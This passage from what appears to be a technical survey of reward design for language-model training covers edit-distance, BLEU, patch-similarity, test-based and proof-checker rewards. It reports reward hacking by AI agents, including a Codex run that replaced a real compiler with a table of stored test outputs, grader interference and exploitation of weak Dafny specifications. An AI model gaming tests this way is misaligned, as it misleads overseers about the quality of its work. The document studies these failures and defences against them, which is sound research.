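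In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) filter commits more strictly and on a much larger scale. They start with commits that each change a single file and use trained classifiers to find those that concern correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. They keep only commits that a project merged through a pull request and did not later revert, and only from projects with some sign of good practice, such as at least five contributors. Several language models must then agree that the change has one clear purpose. Finally, a language model writes an instruction to which the code could be a response.

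Each filter addresses a way the inference can fail. Acceptance by the project means someone other than the author probably approved the change, while a later reversal suggests it was a mistake. The single-purpose rule removes commits that mix an improvement with unrelated changes. People wrote both versions, so a reward model can't identify the preferred version by detecting AI text. The training commits date from before March 2019, and the test commits date from June 2019 onwards and come from different repositories, which reduces the risk of testing on code the model saw in training.

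The full training set has more than 350,000 pairs, including programming-contest solutions and code with deliberately inserted bugs. The largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, chose the better version 91.8% of the time on a test covering eight programming languages, compared with 81.2% for the best earlier model. The Themis model's accuracy ranged from 85% on speed to 95% on memory use. Many of the test pairs came from the same kind of commit filtering as the training data, which probably favours Themis.

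Single-purpose pairs evidently work better as part of a varied collection than when a model trains on one purpose alone, though the varied collection also contains many more examples. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on readability pairs got 71.1% of readability comparisons right, whereas one trained on all five qualities got 86.1%. Paul and colleagues expect the single-purpose rule to make reward hacking harder, but they did not compare it with training on mixed-purpose commits.

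The Themis reward models were tested for how easily they could be misled, using pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks that fool automated judges. The 32-billion-parameter model chose the correct program 81–83% of the time, depending on the language. The 8-billion-parameter model did so 72–75% of the time, about the same as CodeScaler, a reward model of equal size that specialises in correctness. Themis was far better than CodeScaler at judging readability and security, but at this size its broader training did not make it noticeably harder to fool.

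## Rewards that measure distance to a finished version

A preference pair made from a draft and its revision records which version is better, but not how much the editor changed. A draft with one misplaced comma and a draft that needed a complete rewrite get the same label. Revision distance measures the amount of change, and developers have turned it into a reward in two ways.

If a finished version exists, such as the patch that a software project accepted, a developer can base the reward on the distance between it and the policy's output. The finished version earns the highest possible reward, so optimisation cannot push the policy past it. But a good answer that looks different from the finished version gets a low score.

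The other way is to train a model to predict how much revision an output still needs. This model can score an output without a finished version to compare it with, and in principle it could give the top score to a good answer of any form. But its score is learned, so a policy can exploit its errors as it can those of any other reward model.

### Counting edits

The simplest distance between two texts is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. A computer finds it by working up from the beginnings of the two texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the output and the first j characters of the reference. If i or j is zero, D(i, j) is the larger of the two. Otherwise it is the smallest of

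D(i − 1, j) + 1

D(i, j − 1) + 1

D(i − 1, j − 1) + (0 if the two latest characters match, 1 if they differ)

These are the costs of deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, convert the distance D between the complete texts into a reward from 0 to 1:

reward = 1 − D / (length of the longer text)

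Suppose the reference is a line of Python that checks whether n has reached a limit.

| Line | Correct? | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if n >= limit:` | Yes (the reference) | 0 | 1.00 |
| `if n > limit:` | No | 1 | 0.93 |
| `if limit <= n:` | Yes | 10 | 0.29 |

The wrong line is missing one character, and the program gives the wrong result only when n equals the limit. The last line tests the same condition as the reference, but turning one into the other takes ten edits, for example deleting five characters before the word "limit" and inserting five after it. If a policy wrote both of these lines, reinforcement learning would make the wrong one more likely.

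The policy also can't predict which of several good versions will be the reference. Suppose the two correct lines are equally likely to be the reference. Either one then scores 1 half the time and 0.29 the other half, an average of 0.64. The wrong line `if n > limit:` also averages 0.64, and so does `if limit:`, which omits `n`. Maximising the average score therefore doesn't favour a correct line over either wrong one.

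### A reward with a known maximum

Nobody knows in advance which output an ordinary reward model will score highest. In Gans's example it was answer C, the worst of the three. With Levenshtein distance, only the reference can get a reward of 1, so a stronger search has no rare, overrated answer to find, and a policy that reaches the maximum is good as long as the reference is.

The guarantee holds only at the maximum. A policy that switches from `if limit <= n:` to `if n > limit:` gains 0.64 in reward and breaks the program. No threshold below 1 rules this out in general, because one character can make a long program fail.

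Clay and colleagues tested the distance reward on a deliberately simple task, in which the policy had to produce one particular 68-character film quotation. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B produced it in about 0.5% of its outputs. A reward for the exact quotation alone raised this to 10%, while the distance reward raised it to 49%. Most attempts fail, and partial credit lets the policy learn from the failures that come closest. The distance reward did not help Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation before or after training with either reward.

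Partial credit also had a drawback. When the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the quotation, so that it started at 14%, the distance reward produced fewer exact matches than the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues think this is probably because the distance reward gives too little extra for getting the quotation exactly right, since leaving off the last word still earns 0.94.

### Overlap with a reference answer

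*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a computed distance did surprisingly well on open-ended questions, even though they have many good answers. The paper used BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU finds the share of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference. It then takes a weighted geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

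In an initial check, BLEU agreed with 74% of about 900 human votes from Chatbot Arena when it had five reference answers per question, all written by other language models. Two strong reward models agreed with about 77% of the votes, and always choosing the longer answer agreed with 65%. A single reference from a leading model gave over 72% agreement, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 61%, less than always choosing the longer answer.

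They then trained three policies on 5,000 prompts, each with one reference, and compared the results with those from training against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The scores are averages over four benchmarks in which a language model judged the answers.

| Policy | Before training | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
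| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Two members of the team also compared 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B policies without knowing which policy wrote each answer. One rated the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

BLEU probably works on factual questions because good answers share names, numbers and layout even when they share few sentences. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the better answer matched the reference on the number 6.1 and on the headings for the two languages. BLEU was a poor guide in mathematics, where good answers overlap less because equivalent expressions can look quite different. The policies made only one pass over a small set of prompts, so the experiment shows that BLEU is useful under moderate optimisation but not how it behaves under much more optimisation.

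### Similarity to the real patch

Text similarity seems a worse reward for code than for prose, since one character can decide whether a program works. But running tests on real software requires installing each project and everything it depends on, while text comparison needs only the accepted patch. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used text comparison to train Llama 3.3 70B on bug reports from public repositories. Each prompt contained a bug report and the full text of the relevant files. The model reasoned about the problem and wrote edits, which a program converted to a patch. Outputs in the wrong format received a reward of −1. For all others, the reward was the similarity between the model's patch and the one the project had merged.

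The similarity came from Python's standard SequenceMatcher, which finds the longest stretch that two texts share and then searches for further matches on either side of it. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. This method penalises moved text less than Levenshtein distance does, but it still scores the wrong version of the example line higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.64 for the correct alternative.

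Comparing patches rather than whole files was important because, if a repair changes one line in a thousand, the unrepaired file is already almost identical to the finished version. An empty patch has nothing in common with the real one, so it scores zero.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version that earned 1 for reproducing the real patch exactly and 0 for any other patch in the right format. Both versions learned the format about equally well, but the one with the continuous reward fixed more bugs. The average exact-match reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real patches are too varied for a policy to reproduce them exactly.

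The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes this problem worse because it learns only from differences in reward within a group of 16 attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in 1,000 matches the real patch exactly, about 98% of groups contain no match, and the model can learn only the format from the exact-match reward in those groups.

Wei and colleagues measured repair alone by giving each model the files that needed changing and letting it write one patch per bug. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked.

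| Model | Edits in the right format | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| The same, majority vote over 20 samples | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original Llama comes from learning the format. When Llama's edits were in the right format, they fixed 44% of issues, compared with 36% for the trained model, although Llama may have managed the format mainly on easier issues. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is more informative because both models wrote nearly all their edits in the right format. The model trained with the similarity reward scored 5.2 points higher. The best-known result from this work, 41.0%, also depended on writing 500 patches for each issue and running generated tests to choose among them.

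The training doesn't seem to have damaged other abilities. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 70.9% to 73.7% when the researchers ignored differences in answer format. But in an earlier attempt, the prompts contained only the files that the real patch had changed, and the policy learned to edit every file it saw. The researchers fixed this by adding relevant files that needed no changes.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the policy from exploring repairs that work equally well but look different. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using similarity to supplement test results when outputs rarely pass, and using it alone only where tests can't run. Even then, it advises against treating a high similarity score as evidence that the code is correct.

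### Comparing what two patches do

A language model can recognise that `if limit <= n:` and `if n >= limit:` mean the same thing. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this ability to train NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They ask another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the policy's patch and the real one are semantically similar, and use the probability it gives to "yes" as the reward. The reward is instead fixed at 1 for a patch identical to the real one, 0 for a patch that leaves the code unchanged, and −1 for a patch that cannot be parsed.

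They compared this semantic reward with a lexical one, which compares text as SWE-RL does. They also tried replacing every similarity score below 0.5 with zero. The policy was an intermediate version of the 14-billion-parameter model. The figures are the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it fixed, averaged over four runs.

| Reward | Given the right files | Given four retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
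| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical, low scores set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic, low scores set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Semantic similarity beat lexical similarity in both settings, but by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, or about two and five issues out of 500. These differences are small enough that another set of training runs might reverse them. With retrieved files, the lexical reward still achieved more than two thirds of the best improvement.

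Setting low scores to zero helped the lexical reward slightly and the semantic reward not at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while low semantic scores are still informative. Removing the low lexical scores gained only one or two issues, so the experiment is weak support for a threshold of 0.5. It is plausible that low lexical scores are unreliable, however, because a patch that shares little text with the real one may be a different correct repair or nonsense, and lexical similarity doesn't distinguish the two. Removing low scores doesn't correct errors at the top of the scale, where `if n > limit:` would keep its score of 0.96.

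The semantic reward loses the known maximum, because a patch can score close to 1 without matching the reference if Kimi-Dev-72B judges it similar. A policy could therefore learn to write patches that mislead the judge. The judge should be harder to mislead than a reward model that receives only the policy's output, because it can compare each patch with the real one. Repair rates rose in these runs, so any exploitation did not cancel the benefit.

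### Distance to an edit of the same output

A computed distance penalises a correct alternative because someone wrote the reference without seeing the policy's output. The problem mostly disappears if an editor edits that output to produce the reference. A programmer who receives `if limit <= n:` can leave it unchanged, so the distance is zero.

Writing assistants collect such edits during normal use. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) presents a method for reducing the distance between an assistant's draft and the user's edited version. The method infers the user's preferences from past edits. It reduced the distance by 31% in summarisation and 73% in email writing, in tests where a language model played the user.

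Fewer edits do not always mean a better draft. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, simulated "weak" users, who correct a draft for only some of their preferences each time. A draft that ignores five preferences may then be penalised for only the two or three that the user corrects. Real users may also overlook mistakes. In experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluators with limited time accepted many wrong answers, and users will not edit a wrong answer they believe is right. A policy trained to reduce editing could therefore learn to make its faults harder to notice.

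Misra and colleagues divided the number of edits by the length of the draft to get the penalty, which can also reward padding. If a user makes 20 edits to a 100-word draft, the penalty is 0.2. If the assistant pads the draft to 200 words and the user leaves the padding in, the same 20 edits give a penalty of only 0.1.

One way to use real edit distances with little risk is to choose among a few finished policies. Misra and colleagues trained three policies on logged edits, by imitating the edited versions, by preferring each edited version to its original, and by combining the two objectives. For each of 200 new requests, an algorithm then picked the policy with the lowest value of

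average edit cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the request, N is how often the algorithm has already used that policy, and α sets how readily it tries policies it has used little. Across four combinations of task and training data, this approach was never more than 0.16 above the lowest average cost. Imitation alone was up to 0.58 above it, and preference training alone up to 0.87. The policies don't change during this stage, so none of them can learn to exploit the cost.

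### Revision Distance as an evaluation metric

A language model can propose the edits when no users are available. In *From Model-centered to Human-Centered*, Ma, Qing and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list the revisions that would bring a draft closer to a reference, and called the number of revisions Revision Distance. If there is no reference, GPT-4 revises towards an ideal version that it never writes out. They used the metric to evaluate text and did not train a policy with it.

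The list of edits explains the score, and it can include changes that word overlap misses. In one of the paper's examples, a draft describes two earlier methods in the opposite order from the reference. ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, gives the draft a perfect score on single words and word pairs, while GPT-4 lists the reordering as an edit.

Across 147 emails, letters and articles, drafts by Mistral 7B had an average count of 3.20, compared with 2.79 for drafts by the stronger Mixtral 8x7B. In 41 writing tasks, each with one chosen and one rejected response, the metric matched the choice 76% of the time when used without references. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%.

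The revision count would be easy to exploit as a training reward because every revision has the same weight. A draft that needs one complete rewrite would beat a good draft with three typos. A policy could also score better by writing less, since shorter drafts have fewer places to suggest a change.

### Learning to predict the remaining revision

Asking a person or a large model to edit every output during reinforcement learning would be slow and expensive. A learned distance avoids this. Misra and colleagues describe a cost model f that sees a request x and a draft y and predicts the edit cost c that followed. Training minimises the average of

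(f(x, y) − c)²

over the logged edits, and the policy then tries to reduce the predicted cost. They warn that the predictions may be wrong for drafts unlike those in the logs, which is the usual route to over-optimisation. Their proposed safeguard considers every cost model that fits the logs about equally well and uses the highest cost that any of them predicts. A strange draft then looks good only if all these models agree that it needs little editing. Finding that highest cost is impractical in general, and Misra and colleagues left the method out of their experiments.

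In *Leveraging Human Revisions for Improving Text-to-Layout Models*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did train a policy against a learned distance, but for page layouts instead of text. The policy was PLay, a model that turns a description such as "a login screen" into an arrangement of buttons, images and text boxes for a phone. It had learned from old Android apps, and its layouts looked dated. Four professional designers revised them in Figma, a design program, while a plug-in recorded every step. The experiments used 836 revised layouts.

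The researchers labelled each intermediate layout with its Chamfer distance from the designer's final version. In its standard form, this measure averages the distance from each element in one layout to the nearest element in the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and adds the two averages. Suppose a draft has elements at heights 10 and 50, and the final layout has them at 10, 30 and 50. Both draft elements have an exact match, so the first average is zero. In the other direction the distances are 0, 20 and 0, which average 6.7, so the Chamfer distance is 6.7. Adding an element to the draft exactly on top of an existing one leaves the distance at 6.7, although a designer would have to remove it.

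The reward model learned to predict this distance from the intermediate layout alone, and a smaller predicted distance gave a higher reward. A second version, called Keystroke, predicted how much longer the designer would take to finish. A third was an ordinary preference model, trained on pairs to score the final layout above an intermediate one. Because there were only 836 layouts, the researchers first trained all three on synthetic examples, which they made by randomly moving, resizing, adding and removing elements in finished layouts.

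The researchers compared the resulting policies by FID, which here measures the statistical distance between each policy's layouts and final layouts held out from training. A lower FID is better.

| Source of layouts | FID |
|---|---|
| PLay before this training | 76.6 ± 0.3 |
| Trained with the preference reward | 72.4 ± 2.6 |
| Trained with predicted editing time | 70.1 ± 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the final layouts | 68.9 ± 0.6 |
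| Trained with predicted Chamfer distance | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| Designers' other final layouts | 63.1 ± 3.0 |

Predicted Chamfer distance closed 58% of the gap to the designers' own layouts, and the preference reward closed 31%. Information about how much revision remained therefore seems to have been useful. But the preference model was at a disadvantage because its pairs treated an almost finished layout and a barely started one as equally bad. Pairs of earlier and later steps might have narrowed the difference. Predicted Chamfer distance did no better than direct imitation on this measure, although Xie and colleagues found that imitation changed the layouts more and gave less consistent quality.

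Editing time was probably the weaker label because it depended on both the layout and the designers, who worked at different speeds. The median revision took 503 seconds, but a few took extremely long.

A second measure, DocSim, gives a different ranking. It scores the similarity between layouts, with higher meaning better. The preference reward scored 0.31 and predicted Chamfer distance 0.28. However, the untrained PLay also scored 0.31 and the designers' own final layouts only 0.16, so DocSim is a poor measure of what the designers wanted. Designers did not rate the trained policies' layouts, which would have been a better test than either measure.

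PLay is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Xie and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the last ten steps because training the earlier ones led to exploitation of the reward and to mode collapse, in which a model produces nearly the same output every time. They don't describe the exploits or report which rewards were exploited. Early steps largely determine the overall arrangement, so training them gives the policy more freedom to reach layouts unlike those the reward model learned from.

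A predicted distance allows one simple check that a preference score doesn't. A real distance can't be negative, but a network trained to minimise squared error can predict a negative one. Treating negative predictions as zero would stop the policy from earning extra reward for layouts whose predicted distance is below zero. It would not catch a bad layout that the model wrongly predicts to be finished.

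## Rewards from running tests

For a programming-contest problem, a grader extracts the final program from the policy's answer, runs it on a set of test inputs within a time limit, and compares each output with the expected one. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an open-weight model trained on such problems received a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, so a program that passed 19 of 20 tests received 0.

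Developers usually check a change to existing software with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after the accepted repair, so it checks the requested change. The other passes before and after the repair, so it catches damage to features that already worked.

Most of the features that policies exploit in learned reward models earn nothing when the reward comes from running tests. Polished prose, padding and apologies don't change what the program does. A correct program also doesn't lose reward for looking unusual. The line `if limit <= n:`, which scored only 0.29 on edit distance, passes the same tests as the reference `if n >= limit:`. Running the code shows this directly, whereas a learned verifier would have to predict it from the text.

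The wrong line `if n > limit:` also earns the full reward if no test covers the case where n equals the limit.

### How wrong programs pass

The simplest reason a wrong program passes is that the tests omit some cases. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, inspected programs that passed the original tests of two popular benchmarks but failed larger test suites. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to integers passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program failed on an empty list. A policy can benefit from ordinary bugs like these without ever seeing the tests. Tests for contest problems also omit cases. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) proposes having a model search for valid inputs that expose wrong programs and adding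 them to the test suite.

A policy can also fit its program to the tests if it has information about what they check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task on which a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. The program evaluated formulas given in the task's specification and set one of the graded quantities to zero. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, but the tests didn't require one, so their scores weren't evidence that they could write one.

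Finally, a policy can interfere with the grading, so that the verdict no longer depends on how well its program works. This can happen when the policy and the grader share an environment or when the policy can access the expected answers, and adding test cases doesn't prevent it.

Tests can also reject correct work. Of the 28 defects the same audit found in its graders, 24 made them reject correct work and only two made them accept incorrect work. Such rejections do less harm in a search, where the policy can keep trying until a correct program passes, than in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns to avoid an approach that works.

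### More attempts, more wrong programs

With pass-or-fail tests, best-of-n amounts to sampling until a program passes. Suppose that one attempt at a task is correct and accepted with probability a, and wrong but accepted with probability b. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that N attempts end in a correct program:

a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one program passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/(a + b) is the share of accepted programs that are correct. It doesn't depend on N, so making more attempts at a single task doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

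The share can rise when tasks differ in difficulty, as Stroebl and colleagues explain. In the example below, 50 tasks are easy and 50 are hard. An attempt is correct half the time on an easy task and 1% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and 2% of wrong ones on both kinds of task. In the last column, each correct program adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts 4.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong | Net value |
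|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 1.5 | 5.5% | 19.5 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 3.7 | 7.7% | 29.7 |
| 10 | 53.4 | 9.7 | 15.3% | 14.8 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 32.6 | 33.4% | −65.4 |

After three attempts, most of the easy tasks have an accepted program, so further attempts go mainly to the hard ones. The tests for hard tasks are just as strict, but correct programs are so rare that two thirds of the accepted ones are wrong.

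The number of correct programs also keeps rising, so extra attempts do no harm if wrong programs carry no penalty. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong program, the best limit is three attempts, and allowing 100 is much worse than making none. Even with unlimited attempts, only about 66 of the 100 tasks end with a correct program, so more attempts would not match a stronger model that solves 70 on the first attempt.

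Stroebl and colleagues found both effects in real models. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and used larger test suites to decide which were correct. Programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on the number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four models they examined. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the gap between weak and strong models, so other test suites could give quite different limits.

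Iyengar has since confirmed a link between ability and false positives on extended versions of these benchmarks and on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems. He uses a different measure, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises with a model's ability, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. This is compatible with the earlier result. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. Wrong programs then make up 29% of the weak model's accepted programs but 3% of the strong model's.

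Iyengar also proves that, with N attempts, false positives lower the chance of a correct result by at most N times the average rate at which wrong programs pass. If that rate is 2%, the loss over three attempts is at most six percentage points. Imperfect tests are therefore good enough for light search, much like imperfect reward models.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

HumanEval and MBPP problems need only a short function. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, on 30 much larger tasks. The reference solutions range from a 1,500-line parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

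For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and validation tests that it can run as it works. Each validation test covers one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features without adding requirements. In the database task, for instance, separate validation tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the validation pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

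They tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. A search procedure called the agent repeatedly, in one of three ways:

- Linear search revises a single program and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises a single program, but keeps the version with the best validation score.
- AIDE grows a tree of versions, drafting new programs and repairing or improving the most promising ones.

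Validation scores were close to the maximum in most settings. Claude Code's held-out scores were about 43 to 48 points below its validation scores under all three procedures. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, however, had its largest gap with AIDE, so no procedure was reliably safer.

The paper also includes the same team's earlier study on other benchmarks. On KernelBench, agents speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. On ALE-Bench, they improve solutions to problems such as scheduling and packing. In 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, the visible score rose without any real improvement. These figures are shares of optimisations, so they aren't comparable with SpecBench's differences between pass rates.

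On SpecBench, the gap tended to grow with the size of the project. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Less capable models had larger gaps even when their validation scores were nearly the same. Longer searches did not close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse.

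The clearest case of over-optimisation was on the C compiler task. During one AIDE run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the validation tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex later produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the validation tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the table because its validation score was higher.

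Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every validation test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Calling this reward hacking seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that honestly tried to build a complete database and failed would have the same kind of gap between its validation and held-out scores. The gap is a good measure of how far validation scores overstate a program's quality, but it is weak evidence that the agent meant to exploit the tests.

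Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Extra tests can point an agent to a missing requirement, but they don't help much if the agent can't meet it.

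A test suite can also leave out a whole category of requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 built a separate C compiler under human supervision, using the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 programs for testing compilers. The compiler passes the entire suite and 97.8% of SpecBench's validation tests for the compiler task, but only 83.3% of the held-out tests. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, which the torture suite does not check. The 83.3% is inflated because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite. On the other 149, the pass rate is about 66%.

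### A line of agents in which hacking fell

More optimisation doesn't always bring more hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly rewrite a research agent that tries to improve a given program's score on a fixed budget. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and graded each resulting agent on a set of research tasks. Seven rewrites beat all earlier grades, and each of these became the new starting point. The agent's language model stayed the same, so only the code that manages its searches, prompts and memory could improve.

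The researchers then measured hacking on KernelBench, which they had not used in the selection. Each agent made kernels faster in isolation, and the researchers inserted these kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speed-up.

The hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the best agent after 47 steps and 32% for the final agent. The baseline, an agent people developed over two years, also had a rate of 39%. There were 38 cases, so these rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases for the evolving agents and 15 for the baseline. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably more than chance, but the difference of three cases between the final agent and the baseline could easily be luck.

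The way the agents were graded may explain the fall. Their grades came from held-out scores that they never saw, so selection favoured agents whose solutions carried over to new data over those whose solutions fitted only the visible score. That tendency may have extended to kernels. SpecBench's search procedures, in contrast, had only the visible tests to guide them.

Changes to the prompts may also have helped. Each request for code that the final agent sent to its language model included a reminder that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable. Similar interventions had mixed results in the team's earlier study, in which agents reviewed their own runs for signs of hacking. Two of the four versions reduced hacking on KernelBench from 78.5% to about 60%, while the other two had no benefit. On ALE-Bench, one of the successful versions raised the hacking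 rate from 44% to 65%.

The search method had also changed. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, while the final agent pursued several strategies at once, including one for simple and robust solutions. The final agent also had a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but this cannot explain the reduction in hacking. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's runs, they found that the rule had never changed which program it chose. They could not identify which rewrites reduced hacking.

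The result may also depend on how long the agents work. These KernelBench runs lasted only 20 steps. In the earlier study, the difference between visible and real success on KernelBench grew from 26 points at step 10 to 58 points at step 100.

### How developers protect tests

Developers can prevent interference by grading the work somewhere the policy can't reach. Reflection applied each submitted change in a separate environment, so that nothing else the policy had altered would affect the grading. It also removed later project history and other files that might reveal the accepted solution. A language model then reviewed the submissions that passed, and any it classified as successful hacks received zero reward.

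Other safeguards remove bad tasks before training starts. For command-line tasks, Reflection ran two scripts five times each. The script containing the reference solution had to earn the full reward every time, and a script that did nothing had to earn no reward every time. An adversarial agent then tried to get the full reward with wrong or incomplete work, and Reflection dropped every task on which the agent succeeded. In mathematics, where the check covers only the final answer, Reflection removed questions with guessable answers because they can teach a policy to guess instead of reason.

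In an outside evaluation by the security company Gray Swan, the finished model still adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests in 6 of 44 episodes. The evaluation had no comparison model, so it didn't measure how much the safeguards helped.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, measured the combined effect of similar safeguards. They made tasks by removing a working feature from a software project and asking the policy to rebuild it. Tests had to fail twice on the project without the feature and pass four times with the original code restored, each time in a fresh environment. One agent searched for leaked copies of the removed code. Another checked attempted solutions for correct programs that failed the tests and wrong ones that passed. Ye and colleagues also discarded tasks that a strong model always or never solved.

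The researchers trained the model MiMo-V2.5 on different sets of tasks and compared the results. DeepSWE is an outside benchmark of software repairs, and the validation tasks come from the same filtered collection as the training tasks.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Validation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000, without cleaning or filtering | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
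| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |

A thousand filtered tasks were at least as useful as 8,000 unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench Pro, another outside benchmark, training on the full filtered set scored only 0.59 points higher than training on the unfiltered set. More accurate test verdicts may explain only part of the gains. Since GRPO learns only from differences in reward, discarding tasks that were too easy or too hard would have helped even if every test had been perfect.

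### Proofs instead of tests

Tests check a limited number of inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. In Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, a developer specifies what a program must do, and a checker confirms that it does so for every permitted input. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false positives, which would let a search continue indefinitely without accepting a wrong result. But the proof only establishes that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

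Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on flawed specifications. The model earned a reward of 1 for a program that Dafny's checker verified and 0.1 for one that only compiled. Any other program earned nothing, including one that weakened the specification or switched off the checker. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%, then fell to 53.9% while the training reward climbed to 75.2%.

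Tan examined the policy's answers to five held-out problems and found that the policy was exploiting weak specifications. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned zero passed. Another included a function that computed the answer, and the policy's program called that function. This second program is correct but takes no skill to write. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts.

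Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider collection of 2,334 Dafny problems, and kept 1,149 that were not trivial and had reasonably faithful specifications. The average reward on held-out problems from this set peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end of training. Results were better when the policy was given the checker's error messages and allowed up to four attempts. This training raised the share of problems with a verified solution from 9.7% to 31.1%.

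Writing a correct specification can be a large task in itself. Tan cites a project to formalise a recent result in advanced mathematics in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A team of experts took a month just to state the key intermediate theorem.

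## Rewards from a model's own votes and judgements

Self-evaluated rewards come from the policy's own votes, confidence or grades. They need only a supply of questions, whereas tests and proof checkers can only reward work that someone has specified. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Self-evaluated rewards use no independent evidence, so where the policy is wrong, its reward is often wrong too.

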